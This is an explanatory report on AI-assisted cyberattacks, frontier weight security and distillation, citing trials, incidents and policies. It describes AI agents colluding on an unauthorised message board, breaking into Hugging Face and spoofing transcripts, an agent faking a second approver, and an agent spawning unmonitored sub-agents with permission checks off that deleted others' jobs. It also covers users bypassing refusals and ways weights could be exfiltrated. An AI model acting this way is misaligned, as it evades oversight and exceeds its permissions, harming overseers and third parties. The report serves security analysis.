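A range also has no human attackers, so it can't show what a hobbyist gains by using AI. AISI commissioned RAND to find out. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Only half of them could use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

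The participants tried to complete three simulated attacks from beginning to end, which involved working through networks, taking over operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. RAND sorted them by skill into novices and "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. It did not test expert hackers, so the trial provides evidence about OC1 and perhaps OC2 attackers but not about the experienced professionals in an OC3 group.

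In a RAND study of 157 people, AI made little measurable difference to whether participants completed an attack. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among those who finished, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in speed. Splitting participants by AI access and then by skill left only small groups to compare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

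AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, without making them better at every later task. That would be enough to increase the number of people who attempt attacks, but not to get many of them into a well-defended company.

Safeguards slowed people down but didn't reliably stop them. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of those, or about a fifth of everyone who had AI, needed three or more follow-up requests. The figures don't show how much more participants would have achieved with a model that never refused, which is the kind a determined attacker would look for.

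The trial's results were out of date almost as soon as it ended. In April 2026, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program hung. Most people in the trial had failed the harder challenges, even with up to eight hours to work.

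The change seems to come from agents doing most of the work that chatbots leave to the user. A person using a chatbot has to know what to ask, understand the answer, carry it out and notice when it has gone wrong. Sperisen and colleagues didn't recruit new participants, so they didn't measure uplift the way the trial did. But if novices almost never finish an attack alone, and an agent that anyone can buy finishes it in an hour, the uplift on that attack must be very large.

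This result doesn't carry over directly to AI developers, because the challenges used passive systems with known kinds of weakness, and nobody defended them. Sperisen and colleagues expect novices to be able to breach many unpatched systems, but that is a claim about poorly maintained systems. They want future tests to include defenders who can respond, partly because AI may be helping defenders too, and a test with only attackers can't show that.

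Some evidence also suggests that skilled people gain more from AI than novices. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not in a three-day competition. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams became much more productive with AI, but less skilled teams did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in training people, and the competition predates the newest agents.

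Both results could be right. Novices have more to gain on easy tasks, which experts can do without AI, while experts gain more on hard tasks because, as CSIS explained, they can tell when the AI is wrong. An AI developer is a hard target, so the small professional group probably gains the most of all ordinary attackers. That advantage should shrink as agents get better at detecting their own mistakes.

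### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although no attacker had sent them. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated attack by AI agents lasting several days. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for six days to investigate. METR was not paid for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*,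 an Italian summary of the findings.

The agents were apparently trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. METR also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so the agents' records are an imperfect guide to their reasons, though there is less doubt about what they achieved.

The incident removes one of the doubts that the ranges leave about ordinary attackers, because the agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. They did so without a government's spies, legal powers or years of preparation, and no person chose the target or planned the operation. If such attacks were rare because they needed skilled labour, hundreds of OpenAI's agents supplied that labour here.

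But few ordinary attackers could have done the same, because OpenAI was running its own models on its own computers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 for 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour. At that price, somebody else would pay roughly $370,000 to run 700 agents for 48 hours. This estimate could be well off because the agents at Hugging Face ran on different models and not necessarily for that long. Abill of $370,000 would be far beyond the budget of an OC1 or OC2 attacker but within the $1 million that RAND allows an OC3 group.

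Money may therefore be a smaller obstacle for a large crime group than access to the models. A company that sells access to its models would almost certainly notice one customer running hundreds of agents against the same victim. A group could spread the work over many stolen accounts, but then it would have to keep replacing those the company closed.

The break-in also doesn't show that the agents could have copied closely guarded weights from a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Hugging Face isn't a comparable target, because anyone can download many of the models it hosts.

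### What ordinary attackers can get

The strongest results all come from models in a form that the public can't use. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it gave the model the same "Critical" cybersecurity rating as GPT-6 Astra, and AISI says the Zero Energy results support the rating for both. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for that test, while a criminal who pays for Astra gets it with the safeguards on.

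The evidence doesn't show how much that criminal can still do. AISI tested the models without safeguards and without a person guiding them, while a criminal would face safeguards and could guide the model. Mathur quotes AISI's list of obstacles between a result on a cyber range and a real attack, including safeguards and monitoring by the model's developer, getting into the target, and avoiding or outpacing the target's security team. Participants in RAND's trial often got past refusals by asking again, but they used 2025 models, and a company that screens for hacking can block requests that the model itself would answer.

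Restricted access can also fail, as it did when contractors reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a supplier. Even a short failure can matter, because two weeks is enough for about twenty consecutive Zero Energy runs of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length, and an attacker could run several at once.

Open-weight models are more dependable for criminals, but less capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

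The range of 4 to 7 months covers both short and long tasks, and the lag is greater on long ones. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a long task, it matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, and on average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier even when Anthropic released it. Stealing from an AI developer is a long task, so the relevant lag is probably seven months or more.

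AISI regards its range results as weaker evidence than its results from short tasks, because it has so few ranges. It can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance, and a criminal group with months to spare could make that effort.

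Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly when it involved reverse-engineering software, and the testers tried again. The open models were also cheaper. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. RAND's $1,000 budget for an OC1 attacker would cover 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with DeepSeek.

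Those 840 attempts help an attacker less than they seem to, because repetition helps only if each attempt has some chance of success. A model that always stalls at the same step will fail every time. Cheap runs become dangerous when an open model can complete the route at least occasionally and nobody at the target notices the failures.

Haigh expects open models with abilities like GPT-6.2 Astra's to appear during 2027, citing a lag of 4 to 6 months, slightly shorter than AISI's published range. A lag of 4 to 7 months from Astra's launch would put such a model between March and June 2027. The same lag would put an open model comparable to the first Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

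Delays may well be longer. AISI cautions that it can't predict from its comparison whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Kimi K3's failure in the British and American browser test suggests a larger gap on the hardest exploits. A developer could also withhold the weights of a model that hacks this well.

If Haigh is right, an OC2 attacker will be able to run something like Astra in private at some point in 2027, without safeguards or the risk of losing an account. The attacker would still need to get into the developer's network and avoid its security staff. The months before then are useful mainly because defenders can already use the closed models to find and fix flaws. Haigh wants organisations to patch flaws within hours instead of days.

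## How well developers protect their weights

What criminals could steal with an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra depends on how good the developers' defences are when it arrives.

The main evidence is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, who has studied the companies' security practices, said on the record that the two are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what it takes to stop China (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

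The rating "at or just below SL3" leaves open whether the two companies could stop a good crime group. RAND says that a system at SL3 can likely stop an OC3 attacker, but it makes no such claim for a system just below SL3, which would count as SL2 and should stop only a skilled hacker working alone. Press accounts were therefore a little generous in taking the rating to mean that the companies can stop criminals but perhaps not states. Nobody has published the assessments, so outsiders can't tell how many measures the companies lack.

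In the replies that the press reported, neither company disputed the rating. Anthropic said stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment and called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

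### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic had already admitted much of this in its August Risk Report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, covers the appendix on weights. Anthropic protects its weights under its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which it designed to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who exploit several zero-days in a new chain. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop those attackers.

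Anthropic's statement about its own defences is credible because it is embarrassing. Its statement about everyone else is harder to check, since rivals don't publish their weak points, and it makes Anthropic's shortfall look normal. The rating that the Financial Times reported for OpenAI supports it, however. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the document but did not.

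Excluding insiders matters for ordinary attackers too, because RAND's SL3 should stop a disgruntled researcher as well as a crime group. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion in its policy from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's SL3. This may be part of what Rosen had in mind, though the published quotations don't confirm it.

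According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of Anthropic's policy now recommends that all developers in the industry protect against insiders, including the chief executive, and it names RAND's SL4. But this is a recommendation, which is easier to make than a promise, and the August report still left out sophisticated insiders.

Another problem is that Anthropic promises to stop a class of people, criminals, but one of its exclusions is a method, the new chain of zero-days, which it associates with states. That association made sense when only states could produce such chains, but Hacktron's exploit and the Changsha group's agents suggest that it may not for much longer. If a crime group used AI to build a new chain, Anthropic's promise to stop criminals would conflict with its exclusion of the method.

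Another dispute is over who counts as a corporate spy. Anthropic stores its weights on cloud companies' computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique to which Anthropic's deputy security chief has replied, argues that the company's promise to resist corporate espionage must therefore cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Anthropic probably could not resist a team with that much access to the machines. Such a theft is perhaps unlikely, because the cloud companies would have a great deal to lose from robbing a customer, but one dishonest employee at a cloud company could have some of the same access without the employer's approval.

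Anthropic expects defence to get harder for three reasons, according to the summary on ai.rud.is. The company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, so there are more places to attack. AI models are improving faster than defences, which makes attackers more capable. Anthropic is also closing the legitimate ways to get at a model's abilities, by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder, and this makes stealing the weights more attractive.

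The last of these reasons applies mainly to the strongest models. Someone who just wants a model without safeguards can download an open one. Theft is worthwhile only for capabilities that open models don't yet have, so the incentive to steal depends on how far open models lag behind the strongest ones.

### How the controls work

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. Their purpose is easiest to see by following an intruder who has stolen an engineer's password.

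An engineer's password alone doesn't let an intruder in, because Anthropic also requires a hardware security key, a small device the engineer must have in hand. The system then checks that the computer is approved and that the request comes from an approved place on the network. Someone who takes over an open session has limited time to use it, because users of the most powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour.

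An intruder who gets that far must also deceive or recruit a second person, because two-party approval prevents anyone from accessing the weights alone. This is a strong control when the two approvers are different people. In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent with its safeguards off proposed a malicious change to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. Hardware keys would make the same trick harder at Anthropic, but a busy colleague who approves requests without reading them would make it easy again.

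Other controls limit what an intruder can do once inside. Allowlisting lets a machine run only programs the company has approved, so the intruder's own tools won't start. Segmentation divides the network to keep a break-in in one part from spreading to the rest. Restrictions on storage locations stop anyone moving a copy of the weights to a less guarded place, and central monitoring checks for unusual behaviour across the whole system. The tenth control limits how fast data can leave.

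These measures are sound, and most would hinder a state as well as a criminal. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but removed the caveats from the public version without saying which six measures they applied to. That is reasonable, since a list of exceptions would help a thief, but it means readers cannot judge from the public list how well the measures work at Anthropic.

In a company post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had concluded by early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was using far more AI agents internally than its access and monitoring systems could handle. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting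 strict criteria, which most had done by early summer.

As a result, fewer human and automated accounts have permanent access to systems that hold weights. The company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic unless someone has approved it. Internal services also have to prove their identity to one another before they communicate, so a compromised service can't simply request data from another.

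An AI agent with access to the weights is a kind of insider. The August report described an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. The company found out because one of them deleted many of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic believes it was a mistake and says new controls would very likely prevent a repeat. But if an outsider had taken over such an agent and only read files, no missing jobs would have alerted the company.

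### How long the weights take to leave

The limit on outgoing data makes the weights' large size an advantage for the defender, as Anthropic explained when it introduced ASL-3, in a passage AI for Less Suffering quotes. At 10 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte file takes about 28 hours to transfer. If the developer cuts the rate to 100 kilobytes a second, the transfer takes about 116 days.

But slowing a theft helps only if somebody notices before the transfer is complete. Suppose a poor security team has a 1 per cent chance of spotting it on any given day.

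| Rate at which data leaves | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Chance that the team notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 1% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 11% |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 69% |

Even a poor team, with a 5 per cent chance of detecting a transfer each day, would almost certainly catch the slowest one, but it would miss the 28-hour one about 94 times in 100.

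A capable thief might cut the 116 days to 29 by storing each number less precisely, which would shrink the file to a quarter of its size but somewhat reduce the model's quality. Using four separate channels, each at the permitted rate, would have the same effect, so a limit should apply to all outgoing data combined rather than to each connection. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from copying the file to a drive and carrying it out of the building, which is one reason the higher levels of RAND's scale emphasize staff and premises so heavily.

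A developer can tightly limit how much data leaves a training cluster, but it can't do the same for the servers that answer customers. If 100,000 people are each receiving 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, the answers come to 20 megabytes a second, or a terabyte every 14 hours. A thief who could hide pieces of the weights among the answers would have plenty of room. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to detect this kind of theft.

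These bandwidth limits can't protect algorithmic insights, because even at 100 kilobytes a second, a three-kilobyte page of text can be sent out in 0.03 seconds. A developer has to protect those insights by restricting who learns them.

In July 2025 the Financial Times described an OpenAI policy called "information tenting", under which far fewer employees could see new algorithms. Staff developing the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was inside the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in a shared office, according to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian account of the article. OpenAI also kept much of its technology on computers cut off from other networks and let nothing connect to the internet without specific approval. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* reports that the company also put fingerprint scanners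 in its offices.

A year later, Hacktron's researchers still reached OpenAI's code repository, so the company's internal access restrictions evidently had a gap it hadn't noticed. The weights, however, may well have been on one of the isolated systems.

### Promises from the other developers

The ratings the Financial Times reported cover OpenAI and Anthropic. For the wider industry, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, outsiders depend largely on developers' own safety policies. In the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from August 2024, METR found that every policy it studied tied security to capability. As a model approaches a dangerous threshold, such as being able to help develop biological weapons, the developer commits to securing its weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves.

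"Increasingly sophisticated" describes a trend but doesn't specify a level. Anthropic's standard is more useful to an outsider because it lists which attackers it should stop and which it won't, even if the list is disappointing. Developers can also easily change such promises, as Anthropic's revision on insiders shows, and a developer that writes its own policy usually also decides whether it has complied.

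### A postponed training run

The strongest evidence that Anthropic takes weight security seriously is that it delayed training its next model. After the Financial Times report, a spokesperson said the company had put off the training by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened restrictions on the computers it uses for development, according to Ynet.

The company's own account mostly supports this. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the delay on 30 November, four days before the article appeared, so it was not a response to the bad publicity. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes ways to regulate AI and describes steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had moved pretraining, the first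 and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay was "primarily" meant to improve both the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend), so accounts that mention only security are incomplete.

The delay also applies to only one model, and Anthropic is continuing its research on a smaller scale, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Postponing that model does not directly protect the existing ones that thieves might want today, but it means the company will have better defences before it has something more valuable to protect. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and that it was moving over 100 more people to security, safeguards and alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

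Amodei also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. The company may now be much safer, or it may have been much less safe than anyone thought, and probably both are true to some degree.

### The price of stopping a state

SL4 and SL5 would require developers to work differently. SL4 requires more layers of defence. It also requires hardware that limits outgoing data, such as a cable that physically cannot carry more than 100 kilobytes a second, because an intruder might switch off a limit set in software. SL5 adds the isolated network, except for models that customers are using.

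These measures would affect researchers' daily work. On an isolated network, they couldn't download a software library or ask an outside coding assistant for help, and somebody would have to inspect whatever they brought in. If sensitive work required two people in the room, an engineer who wanted to check something at midnight would need a colleague there. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would also need tighter control over their supply chains. That may be the hardest change to make quickly, since many critical data-centre components come mostly or only from China, according to a report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

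Amodei's essay calls six weeks of lost time "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. A delay may also set a developer back further than it used to. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, a six-week delay now means as much lost progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

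A company that cared only about its lead might decide that six weeks of extra security work wasn't worth the delay. If a theft would wipe out a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese rivals, the work would have to lower the chance of theft by 12 to 23 percentage points to make up for the delay, which is a lot to expect from six weeks. But this calculation counts only the developer's losses. If thieves strip the safeguards from a stolen model and use it to attack hospitals or banks, other people suffer most of the harm, and the developer has no commercial reason to take that harm into account.

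*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, argues that SL5 could take five years of research and a very large investment, and that no company has enough reason to spend so much alone. This lack of incentive is the main argument for involving governments. If a law required the same security of every developer, none would fall behind its domestic rivals by complying. Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match.

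Governments also know things that companies don't. Rosen argued that developers need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Without such help, it is hard to see how a company would learn which of its suppliers a foreign service had compromised. Anthropic made a similar case in an older post, *Frontier Model Security*, proposing to treat advanced AI somewhat like critical infrastructure. The forum post warns that government involvement has its own risks. One is surely that officials who help guard a model will expect a say in how the company uses it, and the licensing order of June 2026 showed how much say they can demand.

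RAND wrote in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would need investment "starting today". More than two years later, the two developers with published ratings are at SL3 or just short of it. If reaching SL5 takes another five years, developers will get there at the end of 2031, more than four years after Haigh expects anyone to be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. For most of that period, they will rely on defences they designed for criminals without such tools.

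### The record on theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026 states that no theft of a frontier developer's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Later incidents don't clearly change that. Ynet pointed out that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. Anthropic says that the contractors who accessed Mythos Preview took no weights. Amodei wrote that the training delay followed neither a security incident nor a credible concern that one had happened.

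This is not very reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer learns of a theft only if it notices the copying, and developers have missed a lot. Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip. It found that its models had broken into real computer systems from an outside evaluation environment only after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. In his review of the Risk Report, thezvi asks whether Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved on a larger scale, and the same question applies to theft of its weights.

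The lack of any public sign of theft is also stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by a state. A crime group that had stolen a model would probably try to sell it, demand a ransom or publish it, as ShinyHunters does with other companies' data, while an intelligence service would run it quietly. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 20 per cent chance that criminals had stolen a developer's weights, and the same chance that a state had. If a criminal theft would become public eight times in ten, hearing nothing should lower the first figure to about 5 per cent. If a state's theft would become public only one time in ten, hearing nothing should lower the second figure only to about 18 per cent.

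The absence of a known theft is therefore fair evidence that ordinary attackers haven't yet taken a frontier developer's weights, though a victim might have paid a ransom and kept quiet. It is very poor evidence about states, because their best operations rarely become public, as RAND's experts pointed out. A state would also have unusually good reason to keep a theft of weights secret, since the owner would go on using the same model and might never improve its security.

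## Copying a model through its answers

A company that wants the abilities of a rival's model may not need to steal its weights, because the rival sells the model's answers to the public. In distillation, the company trains its own model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). It can get these answers as an ordinary paying customer, while the teacher's weights stay on the developer's servers.

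Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is about companies that covertly distil someone else's model against the owner's terms. Between them, Anthropic and the US government accuse eight Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of doing this.

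### From questions to a second model

The company first decides what its student should learn, such as programming, and gathers thousands or millions of questions. It may write them itself or reuse customers' conversations with its own model. It sends the questions to the teacher, saves the answers and any reasoning that comes with them, discards the poor ones and trains the student on the rest.

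Suppose the question is *x* and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*. At each point in the answer, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training changes the student's weights to make the teacher's actual choices more probable, which means reducing this total:

−log p(*y₁* | *x*) − log p(*y₂* | *x*, *y₁*) − … − log p(*yₙ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₙ₋₁*)

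With natural logarithms, a token adds 2.3 to the total when the student assigns it a probability of 10 per cent, and only 0.1 once that probability rises to 90 per cent.

The total has one term for each token, which helps explain why reasoning is so valuable. The answer "17" to a maths problem gives the student almost nothing to imitate, while 500 tokens of working give it 500 terms to learn from and show it the method. Models learn to reason well through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and receive scores. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* explains that this takes a lot of data and technical skill. A company that copies the reasoning can skip part of that work.

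The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric to provide scores for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way doesn't have to imitate the teacher's wording, and could in principle become better than the teacher at the tasks it is trained on.

The student mainly learns the skills that the questions exercised. But Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can also help with biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little about either. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over. Some are separate programs that screen requests, which the student does not copy, and a student trained on few refusals is unlikely to learn to refuse. The company training the student can add its own safeguards and decide how strict to make them.

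Unlike someone who steals the weights, a distiller gets only an imitation of the teacher and needs a fairly capable model to start from, computing power to train it, and engineers who know how. The distiller also has to keep collecting the teacher's answers as the teacher improves. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

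A developer can also protect a model from distillation by not selling it. Anthropic says that all the campaigns it found targeted models on general sale, and that it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic published its first counts in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. Anthropic's September report covered seven companies and gave counts for five.

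| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
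| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

Alibaba's total comes to about 1.6 million exchanges a day. On the peak day, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million, or roughly 850 each, far more than a person could type.

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Reuters reported. The two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added together. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. Either Alibaba greatly expanded its campaign after Anthropic discovered it, or Anthropic had missed a large part of it.

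Anthropic's evidence about who was responsible seems fairly strong. In February, it said it had traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched details attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. Industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. How the activity is split between companies is also less certain than the table suggests, because several companies bought access through the same resellers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

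The counts are also a poor measure of how much training data each company obtained. Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. It did this almost 300,000 times in ten days, but Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges. DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers' requests. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected from Claude.

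### The joint advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu in a joint advisory. The agencies estimated that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The targets included OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as well as Claude.

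The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, according to CNN. This evidence shows that the companies thought the answers were worth a great deal of effort, but not how much of a finished model's ability came from them, since the companies also needed their own data, computing power and engineers.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) describes the advisory as unusually specific about which models each company targeted. But *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objects that the agencies provided no evidence. The objection has some force, because even a detailed accusation needs records that outsiders can check. The agencies may also have got much of their information from American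 developers, which would make the advisory only partly independent of Anthropic's reports.

Both accusers have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its June letter asked Congress to penalise them and restrict their access to American chips. The US government treats China as its main rival in AI, and Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggests that upcoming talks between the two countries explain the advisory's timing. Other American developers have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security. OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic, but it has its own records, so its account adds some evidence.

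Anthropic also faces a charge of hypocrisy. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that music publishers are suing the company for training Claude on lyrics without a licence. One of the claims covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic says its use was fair. If the publishers are right, the company would have a weaker moral case against others who train on material without permission, though that wouldn't make its counts wrong.

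On 9 September, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the ministry also objects to the terms under which American developers sell access, calling their "overly broad geographic restrictions" unfair. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese company there has no approved way to buy it.

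In defending the technique, the ministry doesn't address the complaint about how the companies got access. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself. It objects to the fake identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys that resellers used to create accounts for the companies. American developers that distil a published Chinese model can download it openly, and its licence determines whether they may train on its answers.

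In July, China's Ministry of Commerce had made a more factual argument, that Chinese models come out very soon after the leading American ones and sometimes lead in certain capabilities. That would be difficult if the Chinese companies were only copying, but it doesn't rule out some copying. A company can train on answers from earlier versions of an American model and, as MiniMax showed, can switch to a new version within a day.

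The companies have said much less than the government. None of the six responded to The Next Web about the advisory, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter.

### How much the students gained

The best test of how much distillation helps would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the teacher's answers and one without, and compare them on tasks unlike those in the questions. Anthropic says it found in experiments that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the companies harvested. It gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether the uplift is a few points on a test or months of progress.

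A White House memo in April acknowledged that copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can match them on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A developer can train a copy heavily on benchmark-style questions, so a good score may exaggerate how much it has learned.

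Independent tests of the finished models fit this description but can't confirm it. The Chinese open-weight models that AISI tested lagged most on long hacking tasks, which might be due to imitation or to a shortage of computing power. The dates are little help either, because Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, the same month as much of the copying that Anthropic counted. Most of those exchanges probably came too late to improve it.

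Some accusations go further than the published evidence. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3. In Anthropic's September report, the requests Moonshot passed on went overwhelmingly to Opus models, which were not Anthropic's most advanced.

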